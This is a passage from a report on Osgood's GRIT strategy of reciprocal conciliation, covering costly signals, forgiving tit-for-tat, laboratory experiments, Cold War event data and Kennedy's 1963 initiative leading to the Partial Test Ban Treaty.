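The reversibility that Bunn wanted protects exploiters as well as honest initiators, because an exploiter can take the step, wait for the rival to reciprocate and then undo it. If an exploiter would take a fully reversible step nine times in ten, seeing it raises A's belief that the initiator is honest from 0.5 to only 0.526. A would need to see eleven such steps to pass the threshold of 0.75, even if the exploiter decided on each one independently.

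One way to ease this conflict is to make a step irreversible but small. If a country with 400 missiles destroys 20, it can't quickly replace them, but it is still safe without them. Another way is to keep a reversible step in force for a long time. A country can end a halt in missile tests whenever it likes, but it can't recover the months of testing it missed. The longer the halt lasts, the more an exploiter gives up, unless it uses the time to prepare the next tests.

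Senders can also make commitments that mainly penalize whoever breaks them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) compares four kinds of costly signal the United States could use to try to convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

- **Sunk costs** fall on the sender at once, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs** also fall on the sender whatever it does, but later, like the cost of maintaining a foreign base.
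- **Tied hands** cost the sender something only if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public promise.
- **Reducible costs** fall on the sender at once, but it recovers some of them by keeping its word. A state might place assets in escrow, for example, and forfeit them if it broke the commitment.

Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs work badly as signals when the prize for exploitation is overwhelming power. Both honest and aggressive states want to avoid a preventive attack, but an aggressive state gains more from avoiding one because it can then exploit its advantage. It will therefore accept any cost an honest state would accept, and wait. Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalise the later betrayal itself, but the penalty would have to exceed an enormous prize.

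Public promises of restraint may do little to constrain a leader. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punish leaders less for breaking an assurance than for backing down from a threat, or don't punish them at all. Hawkish voters may even welcome the breach.

Waiting is especially attractive to a rival whose power is growing. Yoder recalls that China cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation let it keep growing without provoking containment. Restraint is better evidence when it comes from a side already strong enough to exploit its rival. Even then the evidence can go out of date, because a new leader may want different things, or the same leader may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem.

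### Reading acts instead of words

Thomas Schelling used the term "tacit bargaining" for what rivals do when they can't or won't negotiate openly and settle on limits by watching each other's behaviour. He thought such limits had to be conspicuous. If one state stops all its missile tests, its rival can recognise both the limit and any breach of it. If the state only cuts its tests by a fifth, the rival has to guess which tests the limit covers and whether the cut was deliberate. A step can therefore involve a large sacrifice and still fail because the rival doesn't recognise it as an offer.

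Schelling also pointed out that a threat must include a promise. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target believes that stopping will prevent the shot. This conflicts with Osgood's view that threats and promises make each other less believable. Schelling's point seems right for a specific threat with a clear condition, such as a warning to leave an island. Osgood's worry applies better to general hostility, which gives the rival no way to earn the promised restraint.

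Even a clear step that requires a large sacrifice may fail to persuade. Jervis argued that leaders tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. The calculation above depends on how likely A *thinks* an exploiter would be to take the step. If A's officials are sure that an exploiter would take any step, they treat *q* as 1, and nothing B does can change their belief. Yoder and Haynes similarly distinguish a signal's objective credibility, which depends on who really sends it, from its subjective credibility, which depends on how far the receiver's beliefs move.

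Officials in the same government can also disagree about how to respond, even if they interpret the evidence the same way. After three independent steps, each of which an exploiter would take with probability 0.6, an official who started with a 0.5 probability that the rival is sincere reaches 0.82 and wants to respond. A colleague who started at 0.2 reaches only 0.54 and wants to keep racing. The colleague needs five steps to pass the threshold.

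Publicity can make such disagreements last longer. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models rivals who may privately misperceive each other, and whose successors inherit the relationship. Even a small chance that their private messages will leak creates a public reputation, and the two sides can become stuck in either peace or conflict. Osgood's public announcements might therefore help a good relationship last, but they could also make an early failure harder to overcome.

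### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

In a long exchange, A may mistake a kept promise for a broken one, or one of B's generals may break a promise that B's leaders meant to keep. Tit-for-tat performs poorly with both errors. With the usual payoffs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

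Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one defects by mistake. In the next round the victim copies the defection, while the player who made the mistake copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the pattern, and it may leave both defecting. If mistaken cooperation is as likely as mistaken defection, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves and average 2.25. This holds however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes start fewer quarrels but also let each one last longer. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that two such players do no better than two who choose at random.

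A player can avoid most of this by forgiving some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and also cooperates with a fixed probability after a defection. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give a formula for the right amount of forgiveness, which they credit to Molander and to later work by Nowak and Sigmund. It sets two limits:

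- A rival that defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 at first, but loses 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. This doesn't pay if the generous player forgives less than one third of defections.
- A rival that always defects averages more than 3 only if the generous player forgives more than half of its defections.

The lower limit applies, so the generous player should forgive about a third of defections. A single mistake then leads to two further defections on average before cooperation resumes. The proportion depends on the payoffs. For the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, the same formula gives one half.

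Nowak and Sigmund found generous tit-for-tat by running a computer simulation in which 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat competed, and the more successful ones spread. The strategies closest to constant defection did best at first. The one close to tit-for-tat then overtook them, and eventually a strategy that forgave about a third of defections replaced all the others.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players who haven't adapted to errors, but a "contrite" version restores cooperation faster against players who have. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the punishment without hitting back. It can only do this if it knows that it made a mistake, so contrition would help after a rogue general's attack but not after a misread radar screen.

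Another rule, win-stay-lose-shift, repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one. It outperforms generous tit-for-tat in some settings, but a player who always defects can exploit it, which makes it dangerous in an arms race. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* studies games in which players take turns, as rivals do in GRIT. In these games, a cooperative strategy succeeds if it returns to cooperation quickly after an error without letting defectors exploit it too much.

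Osgood's initiator forgives much more than a third of defections, which would invite exploitation if each step risked as much as a full round of the game.

### More than two rivals

Several rivals are harder to trust than one. Suppose A has three rivals, and a single exploiter is enough to cause A's full loss of 6. If A believes that each is honest with probability 0.82, independently of the others, the chance that all three are honest is 0.56, well below the threshold. To reach it, A would have to believe that each is honest with probability of about 0.91, which would take five of the earlier steps from every rival instead of three. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, because one rival's restraint can make the others more willing to hold back.

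Restraint towards one rival can also expose A to another. If A cuts its navy to reassure B, it becomes weaker against C, so even an honest A may refuse. If A keeps its navy because of C, B may conclude that A is preparing to attack B. Yoder argues, relatedly, that a receiver often can't tell which issue motivates a sender's behaviour, and that hostile senders have reason to blame their uncooperative acts on something the receiver cares little about.

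Some rivals may race, or fail to help, because others already bear the burden of restraint. Yoder describes this free-riding in the late nineteenth century, when Britain struggled to tell whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade. The United States could share that preference and still keep its tariffs high while Britain kept its own market open. Likewise, A can't assume that a third rival who ignores its restraint is hostile.

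Punishment is also harder to aim when there are more than two rivals. Between two, tit-for-tat affects only the one that defected. With a third, if A answers B's breach by resuming a general build-up, it also threatens C, who has done nothing wrong. C may then respond to what looks like a breach by A. Four rivals form six pairs, and a misreading in any pair can spread to the rest. Where possible, a narrower response, such as sending troops to the border with B, is safer.

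A promise by A can sometimes be more credible when A's allies are watching, since they may punish A for breaking it. Yoder limits this to allies who are important to A, could realistically leave the alliance, and disapprove of the breach. Allies who fear B as much as A does may prefer that A go back to racing.

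## What laboratory games and Cold War event data show

A perfectly calculating rival would exploit the patience of Osgood's initiator, but real people may respond differently. Psychologists have tested this by having volunteers play games against an opponent that follows GRIT. Political scientists have looked for the strategy's effects in the Cold War by scoring diplomatic acts as friendly or hostile and tracking the scores over decades.

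### Games against a programmed opponent

Marc Pilisuk, the psychologist who recommended GRIT for Ukraine in 2022, had tested Osgood's proposal with Paul Skolnick as early as 1968. Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, later tested it in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), in which 96 people, half of them women, each played 30 rounds against a simulated player. This player cooperated in half of the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it either continued that way or switched to GRIT by announcing a conciliatory strategy, following it, and sometimes retaliating. Both versions of the player cooperated in all of the last ten rounds.

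People cooperated more with the GRIT player than with the erratic one in the middle ten rounds, and the difference lasted through the final ten. In those final rounds everyone faced the same opponent, which always cooperated, so only their experience of the middle rounds could explain the difference.

Lindskold also varied the order of play. Some people chose before the simulated player, some at the same time, and some afterwards, when they could easily exploit its cooperation. GRIT raised cooperation in all three cases. He thought the result in the last case mattered because the initiator in a real conflict usually has to make itself vulnerable first. If he divided his subjects evenly, only about 16 people played each version, so the evidence for that case comes from two small groups.

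The erratic opponent was also easy to beat. The GRIT player explained itself, did what it had announced and punished some exploitation, while the erratic player did none of these. The experiment shows that the full GRIT strategy works better than unexplained, inconsistent play, but not which part of it caused the better result, or whether tit-for-tat would have worked as well.

A later experiment, *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991), compared GRIT with tit-for-tat. Forty men and 40 women played a prisoner's dilemma that was described to them as an arms race and had six options per turn instead of two. Their simulated opponent followed either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and either communicated or stayed silent. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, but people also took advantage of the GRIT player more often.

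Betz suggested that GRIT might need changes to prevent this. One obvious change is to mix in some tit-for-tat, but the mixture had no advantage over plain GRIT when 120 people later played a six-choice game of this kind.

### What made conciliation work

Announcing the policy seems to matter a great deal. In Betz's experiment, GRIT with communication produced more cooperation than any other combination. People also deceived the GRIT player less, so communication protected the initiator as well as persuading the other side. This supports Osgood's insistence on explaining each step.

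The effect of consistency is harder to judge because Lindskold's conciliatory players kept their word. His results can't show how much damage a government would risk by breaking a promise, for example by announcing a withdrawal and then postponing it.

Proportionate retaliation can help. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, had 60 women threaten a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it didn't cooperate. When a woman carried out the threat, the opponent could retaliate with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. The opponent then began sending her honest promises of cooperation. At first, women who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had faced half or twice as much, but the effect faded. This gives some support to the "measured response" in Bunn's account of GRIT, but a short-lived effect in a points game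 is weak evidence for how to respond to a landing on a disputed island.

Of these experiments, the same one comes closest to testing unequal power. An opponent that takes 20 points in return for ten is in effect the stronger side, and its promises persuaded the women less at first than an equal opponent's did. But an opponent that took only five points in return for ten also persuaded them less, so strength alone can't explain the result. The women may have resented the harsh opponent and thought the mild one weak.

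Experiments with a programmed opponent don't test whether a real player would persist with a strategy. John Santa Barbara's doctoral thesis (1972) studied pairs of real players, and found that those who reached a high level of cooperation had followed a strategy of "cautious trust", signalling cooperation while remaining firm. This doesn't prove that the strategy caused their success, because those pairs may simply have contained more cooperative people. But it agrees with Patchen's review of laboratory and international studies. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987) concluded that general reciprocity usually works, provided that a side also uses unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. Patchen recommends initiatives for that particular purpose, which is more modest than Osgood's proposal to make them the whole policy.

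The content of a step can matter as much as its size. *Reaching for ripeness* (Barkat, 2018) put people into simulated conflicts over either resources or identity, and had the other side offer an apology or economic aid. Both gestures made people readier to negotiate in the identity conflict. In the resource conflict, the apology improved five of the six attitudes and behaviours Barkat measured, such as distrust and anger, and aid did no better than the apology even though the dispute was about resources. Osgood's advice to vary the steps looks sensible if an initiator can't guess which kind will move its rival. But Barkat measured readiness to negotiate, and a rival can be ready to talk without restraining itself.

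### When either player may be an exploiter

People could safely trust the GRIT player in these games, but in Yoder and Haynes's test of Kydd's two-round game, the other player might be an exploiter. The 321 players, nearly all undergraduates, were paired at random. Each learned whether their own payoffs were those of an honest player or an exploiter, but knew only the chance that their partner was honest, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

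When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, honest players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves. Since about half the players were honest, a cooperative move was only weak evidence of honesty. That share rose to nearly 85% when the first round was worth twice as much as the second, but fewer honest players risked cooperating. Honest pairs did best when the stakes were between these two levels, as Kydd had predicted.

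But where the chance of honesty was one third, 60–80% of honest pairs ended in conflict even at moderate stakes. This is discouraging for GRIT, which is meant for rivals who distrust each other. However, each pair had only one preliminary round to build trust, whereas Osgood wanted a long series of steps.

### From students to governments

In Yoder and Haynes's game, an honest player who trusted an exploiter in the second round got nothing, when playing safe would have earned 33 cents. A government that trusts the wrong rival could lose a war, which changes how much reciprocation it needs before trusting a rival.

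With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 0 for cooperating with a defector), always cooperating beats permanent mutual defection if the other side cooperates more than a third of the time. If cooperating with a defector instead loses 20 points, the other side has to cooperate more than 91% of the time. GRIT could therefore raise cooperation from, say, 50% to 80%, which would be an excellent laboratory result, and still be too risky for a state that one betrayal could cripple. Osgood's answer is that small steps and a nuclear deterrent keep any single loss small, but the experiments assumed that condition.

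The players also saw each other's moves without error, while governments can argue for months about what a satellite photograph shows. Lindskold's subjects began with an opponent who cooperated half the time, so his games barely test Osgood's hardest case, in which each side has spent years interpreting everything the other does as malicious. The experimenter's program followed GRIT to the end, whereas a president whose first steps brought no reply would face pressure from generals, legislators and voters to stop.

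In some ways, governments are better placed to cooperate than laboratory subjects. They can inspect, negotiate and consult allies between moves, and they gain far more from avoiding a nuclear war than a student gains from an extra dollar. The experiments are good evidence that people often respond to clear, repeated and honest conciliation by cooperating, but they provide almost no basis for estimating how often a government would.

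### Scoring the acts of states

Event data are records of governments' own actions. Coders read news reports and place each act by one country towards another on a scale from very friendly to very hostile. The net cooperation score for a month is the total for friendly acts minus the total for hostile ones.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman used such scores to study four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They noted that game theorists, psychologists and statistical researchers had all come to recommend cooperative initiatives combined with reciprocity. In their own analyses, they found that the three powers' behavior was a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. Routine makes GRIT's effects harder to detect, since a country may be friendly this month mainly because it was friendly last month.

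Goldstein and Freeman also simulated the effects of different strategies. According to *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, the results favoured a version of GRIT in which the initiator's cooperation steadily grows. A version that kept up its unilateral measures without increasing them also produced a trend towards cooperation, but only while the measures lasted. Schneider and colleagues found the first result unsurprising, which makes sense given how the model works. If its equations make each side's cooperation increase the other's, the most cooperative strategy will get the most cooperation back. The simulation also assumes that a rival would keep reacting as it had in the past, even after noticing that the other side had become unusually generous.

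Some evidence suggests that such rivalries don't shift easily. Schneider and colleagues cite work by Michael McGinnis and John Williams, who found that the Soviet-American rivalry between 1948 and 1978 withstood unilateral policy changes and other shocks very well.

### The Soviet initiatives of the 1980s

Goldstein and Freeman described Soviet policy in the mid-1980s as a "super-version" of GRIT, but they didn't test statistically whether it caused the thaw. Schneider and colleagues tested this in 1993, using scores for the 504 months from January 1948 to December 1989. They compared three possible causes of the improvement in Soviet behaviour towards the United States: Gorbachev's rise to power, a GRIT-like series of Soviet initiatives, and American pressure under President Reagan.

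Soviet net cooperation rose by about 35 points when Gorbachev took over in March 1985, and the rise lasted. When the American score was 100 points higher, the Soviet score for the same month was about 24 points higher, so Gorbachev's arrival was equivalent to a 145-point improvement in American conduct. The months in which Moscow announced an initiative showed no significant effect. The evidence that American pressure helped was unclear, because the downturn in American behaviour had begun under President Carter, and the stronger link between the two countries' acts in the Reagan years doesn't show which side caused the improvement.

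The test behind this apparent failure of GRIT doesn't fit the strategy well. Osgood claimed that the initiator's steps would change the rival, so the relevant score is the American one, but Schneider and colleagues examined whether Soviet behaviour became friendlier overall. Osgood also expected many steps to change the climate gradually, rather than in the month of an announcement. In the study's statistical model, any lasting improvement of that kind would have been counted as Gorbachev's effect, because every initiative on the list came after he took power.

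The list's 21 entries include proposals as well as acts. The Soviet Union did suspend nuclear tests in July 1985, but its plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 and its call for a new United Nations monitoring body were only proposals. Schneider and colleagues meant to include only unconditional steps, yet in March 1986 Moscow extended its test halt only until the next American test. The political scientist Alexander George thought the halt too conditional to count as GRIT. Including conditional steps and proposals may have weakened the list, which would make the absence of an effect less surprising.

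The scores are also rough. Two separate projects coded Soviet conduct towards the United States between 1979 and mid-1989, and their monthly results correlated at only 0.52, so each series accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. The correlation for American conduct was 0.61. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the coding scheme they used gives little weight to tacit bargaining, which makes up much of GRIT. Private assurances don't appear in newspapers unless somebody leaks them.

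Even perfectly scored event data wouldn't show what each government wanted. The Soviet series shows 1953 to 1955 as the first cooperative period of the Cold War, and by May 1955 the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. But Evangelista, in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to argue that Washington didn't favour an agreement at the time. If he is right, the two governments were in what game theorists call deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because one of them preferred no deal to mutual restraint. Psychologists can rule out deadlock by choosing payoffs that make mutual cooperation better for both players than mutual defection, but an initiator facing a real rival has to find out whether the rival also prefers mutual cooperation.

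## Kennedy's 1963 initiative and the Partial Test Ban Treaty

When President Kennedy made his best-known gesture to the Soviet Union in June 1963, he already had good reason to think that its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a nuclear test ban. The two had been exchanging private messages about a ban since the Cuban missile crisis. Advocates of GRIT often cite what followed as the strategy's great success, but the earlier messages make it hard to tell how much the public gesture achieved.

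### From the missile crisis to the speech

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before Khrushchev agreed to remove them. He then wrote to Kennedy proposing an end to all nuclear tests and a non-aggression treaty between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The historian Peter Kuznick, writing in American University's *Norman Cousins* (2023), calls Kennedy's response lukewarm.

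Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and antinuclear activist, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He met Khrushchev for more than three hours in December 1962 to convince him that Kennedy also wanted an arms-control treaty. He visited again in April 1963 and brought back Khrushchev's complaint that Kennedy had done little. Kennedy asked how he could show he was sincere. Cousins suggested a speech, and on 1 June he submitted a 16-page draft.

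American and Soviet officials also met privately in January 1963 to discuss a test ban, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian, which publishes the State Department's records. They disagreed about how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By March the Soviet Union would accept three visits a year and the United States wanted seven, according to a letter from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, summarised in another *Editorial Note* from the same office. Kennedy and Macmillan then offered to send senior envoys to Moscow to negotiate directly with Khrushchev, who accepted before Kennedy gave his speech.

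### The speech and the next 45 days

Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington on 10 June. He and his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, had consulted only a few advisers and sworn them to secrecy. *John F. Kennedy at American University* (Bostdorff and Ferris, 2014) explains that Kennedy expected the State and Defense departments to insist on the usual threats and boasts.

Much of the speech sounds like Osgood. In *American University Commencement* (1963), Kennedy warned Americans against a "distorted and desperate view of the other side" and recalled that at least 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War. He said American diplomats had instructions to avoid "unnecessary irritants", and that the country could relax tensions without relaxing its guard. Bostdorff and Ferris found that an early draft quoted a hostile remark by Khrushchev. In the final version, Kennedy blamed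 unnamed propagandists instead.

Kennedy then announced that high-level talks on a comprehensive test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so".

Histories of the period report that Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full and that Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America, the US government's foreign radio service. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech, and the Soviet Union agreed not to test in the atmosphere while negotiations continued. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow.

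Meanwhile, Western governments had detected signs of a possible Soviet test. Records published by the Office of the Historian show Kennedy and Macmillan discussing two suspicious events near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. On 22 June Macmillan gave his views on what to do if the news leaked and whether to write to Khrushchev privately. The mission to Moscow went ahead. Publicly accusing Khrushchev on ambiguous evidence might have ended the exchange in its second week.

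Averell Harriman, who led the US delegation in Moscow, reported in July that Khrushchev seemed ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water without first getting a non-aggression pact, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, 45 days after the speech. The foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

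The table compares the main moves with Osgood's rules.

| Date in 1963 | Move | Where it fits GRIT | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy pledges not to test in the atmosphere | Public, low-risk and easy to check | Conditional on others; cost little |
| 15 June | Khrushchev halts bomber production | Voluntary restraint of a different kind | Hard for outsiders to check |
| 20 June | The two sides agree on a hotline | Widens the exchange beyond weapons | Negotiated, and proposed before the speech |
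| 25 July | Negotiators initial the test ban | A larger step after smaller ones | Negotiated, in talks arranged before the speech |
| Autumn | Washington becomes reluctant to go further | None | Steps should grow when the rival reciprocates |

Only the pledge and the bomber order were unilateral restraints. Even the pledge is a doubtful example of GRIT, because Kennedy would keep it only while other countries refrained from atmospheric testing. But he put it into effect without waiting for Khrushchev to accept it.

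### Etzioni's reading

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave the episode its best-known interpretation in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treating it as a real-world trial of the theory that conciliatory gestures can reduce tension. His account covers much more than the test ban. In June, for example, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to restoring the Hungarian delegation's full status at the UN. In the autumn Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon and approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

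Etzioni bases his case on the order and number of these moves. After a long deadlock, the two countries exchanged many gestures within a few months, and the bigger agreements came after some of the smaller gestures, as Osgood would have predicted. But the Clinton St. Quarterly, which is sympathetic to the strategy, observes that many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically, and that neither side gave up anything it might need later. This is a serious weakness if the gestures are judged as costly signals, since an exploiter could have made most of them too.

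By autumn the exchange was stalling. In passages quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly, Etzioni gave several reasons: the administration worried that Western hopes for further agreements were rising too high, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and Kennedy's advisers seemed not to want more deals with Moscow before the coming election year.

The Soviet response had also been stronger than Washington expected. Khrushchev's government began to offer initiatives of its own. The administration might lose control of the pace if it reciprocated, but it would weaken the new goodwill if it didn't. Critics of GRIT had mostly worried that a rival would take advantage of restraint, but in Etzioni's account the Soviet Union reciprocated and the United States hesitated.

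Osgood's rules offer little help with this problem because they were written for an initiator who wants to keep going. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said the president had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Without a prepared series of steps, the administration had to decide each time whether another was politically feasible.

The stall may have been less complete than Etzioni thought. Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, says Etzioni missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson. Bunn lists reciprocal cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in troops stationed in Central Europe among the steps of this period. These cuts were more substantial than a wheat sale, and they suggest that some reciprocal restraint continued after Kennedy's death in November 1963.

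### How much the speech changed

Bundy also said that he hadn't heard of GRIT until long after the event, but Bunn says that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Both could be right, but Bundy was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and Bunn's post gives no evidence for his claim. Osgood's ideas were in circulation by 1961, when The Harvard Crimson reported on his talk.

If announced restraint reduces suspicion, it should do so whether or not the leader using it has read Osgood. But if Kennedy wasn't following Osgood's rules, the episode can't show that the rules work as a set. At most, it is evidence about a single conciliatory speech and the bargaining around it.

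The more damaging objection is that the main results were already under way before the speech. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a US government record from 1963, describes the speech as the first public word of the Moscow talks, so Kennedy was announcing negotiations that had already been agreed. He also mentioned the hotline as an existing proposal. Bostdorff and Ferris add that Khrushchev had decided to accept a limited ban before Kennedy spoke, although Kennedy didn't know this.

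Kennedy's pledge not to be the first to resume atmospheric testing itself required the United States to give up little. The United States had carried out a large series of atmospheric tests between April and November 1962, and the Soviet Union had finished its own that December, so neither country was testing in the atmosphere when he made the pledge. His scientists had months of data to study, and he could cancel the pledge if the Soviet Union tested again. A government that meant to exploit its rival could have made the same promise while it prepared its next series.

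Khrushchev may also have given up little by halting bomber production, because both countries were coming to rely more on missiles and he may no longer have wanted many new bombers.

A prearranged success is only weak evidence for GRIT, as a rough calculation with invented percentages illustrates. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Kennedy's gesture mattered and that it didn't. If it mattered, the chance of a treaty that year was 90%; if it didn't, the circumstances alone made the chance 60%. Once the treaty is signed, the probability that the gesture mattered should rise only from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. The more likely a treaty already was, the less evidence its signing provides for GRIT.

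Unlike the test pledge, the speech hurt Kennedy politically. In March Senator Thomas Dodd, a fellow Democrat, had said that concessions on a test ban would "court war". After the speech Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman and party spokesman on test-ban policy, called Kennedy's announcements a "soft policy", as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963). The Columbus Dispatch called the speech an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*. A president planning a new arms build-up would have had little reason to make his voters less afraid of the Soviet Union, so Kennedy's words to Americans may have been better evidence of his intentions than his promise about tests.

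Khrushchev seems to have welcomed Kennedy's speech. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that on 26 July he told Harriman it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He had just concluded a treaty with Kennedy and had good reason to be polite, so the compliment is weak evidence that the speech changed his policy. The speech may have helped him defend a decision he had already made. Bostdorff and Ferris describe opposition from Soviet generals, unease among Eastern European governments and hostility from China, which wanted its own bomb. A conciliatory American president would have made a deal easier to justify to the generals and the Eastern Europeans, but not to China.

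The speech most likely helped both leaders reach an agreement they wanted, and reach it sooner. That is a real achievement, since the two governments had failed for years to reach one despite wanting it. But it is much less than turning a hostile rival into a cooperative one.

### Why both sides wanted to stop

Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout over great distances. One component, strontium-90, collects in bones, and researchers had found it in breast milk. In November 1961 the group Women Strike for Peace organised protests by tens of thousands of American women. Soviet scientists measured about as much strontium-90 in western Russia as Americans found in the eastern United States, but Soviet leaders faced much less public pressure.

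Fallout changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described at the start of the report, where a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Let racing mean testing in the atmosphere, and let *c* be the harm that a government suffers from its own tests, through illness at home and angry voters. A side now gets 4 − *c* for racing alone and 2 − *c* if both race.

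- If *c* is below 1, each side still does better by testing whatever the other does.
- If *c* is between 1 and 2, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, which makes this an assurance game.
- If *c* is above 2, each side does better by stopping whatever the other does, and nobody needs to signal anything.

Fallout from the rival's tests is harmful too, but a government suffers it whether or not it tests, so it doesn't affect this choice.

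Both countries had resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 and 1962 despite the fallout, after the Soviet Union broke an informal moratorium. This suggests that the harm alone wasn't enough to make either stop. By 1963 each had just learned a great deal from its latest series of tests, so it stood to gain less from another. The middle case, in which a reassuring gesture can help, therefore seems the best fit. But fallout also contributed much to the treaty by making mutual restraint attractive in the first place.

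Kennedy also wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, a goal Khrushchev could share. In March 1963 he told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. A test ban that other countries joined would make it harder for them to develop a bomb.

### Detecting a test from far away

The treaty's negotiators could avoid the dispute over inspectors because an atmospheric test is very hard to hide. The explosion produces a bright flash, a burst of radio waves, and a low-frequency pressure wave in the air that sensitive instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away. Wind then carries radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft can collect it on filters. Chemists can identify in it a mixture of isotopes that only a nuclear explosion would produce. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test this way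 in 1949, before either government had announced it.

Rock traps most of the debris from an underground explosion and blocks the flash, so distant observers are left mainly with a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. With the seismology of the time, they often couldn't tell which it was unless someone visited the site to look for radioactivity and signs of drilling. The American negotiators therefore wanted inspections, which Soviet officials saw as an opening for spies.

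In 1958 experts from eight countries had estimated that a worldwide network of 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and ten at sea would detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT. They expected it to detect about 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A country that wanted to cheat could use smaller bombs or hope that others would mistake a test for an earthquake.

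Realtime1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban* reports that the Western delegates in Moscow failed to persuade the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to accept on-site inspection, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty created no inspectorate, and each country monitored the others with its own instruments, without needing anyone's permission.

Tests in outer space were an exception, because the experts of 1958 had considered them impractical to detect. The negotiators banned them anyway, and in October 1963 the United States launched the first of its Vela satellites to watch for them. The two governments could already detect the banned tests that mattered most, but AI training leaves no debris comparable to that from a nuclear test.

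### What the treaty left out

The treaty allowed underground tests, so weapons designers continued their work there. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine. A critic quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly went further and said that the treaty's ultimate effect was to legitimise testing. Governments could now, for the first time, answer protests by saying that their tests were within the rules.

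This also helps explain why the bargain was possible. Both sides could still develop new weapons by testing underground, so they gave up only the advantages of testing in the atmosphere. A safe first step will often be like this one, in which the rival can stop one activity and continue with a close substitute. Such a step can reduce tension, but it slows the race only if the substitute is worse or is later restricted too.

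The ban didn't end fallout completely. Underground explosions by both superpowers sometimes vented radioactive gases and particles that crossed borders, as the National Security Archive (2013) found in declassified documents. But open-air tests had caused the great majority of the contamination. Burr and Montford, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, suggest that the treaty was a major public health success because it ended the superpowers' open-air tests.

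The treaty also lasted longer than Kennedy's pledge could have. He had promised restraint only while other states refrained, and China tested a bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. Under the pledge alone, the United States could then have resumed testing. The treaty still bound it, because China had never joined and so had not breached it. The Senate's approval and other governments' signatures had made the step harder to reverse. Even so, the United States kept a programme ready to restart atmospheric tests if the treaty collapsed.

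On 10 June, Kennedy had spoken of an early agreement on a comprehensive test ban, but the nuclear powers didn't sign one until 1996, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

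## The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992

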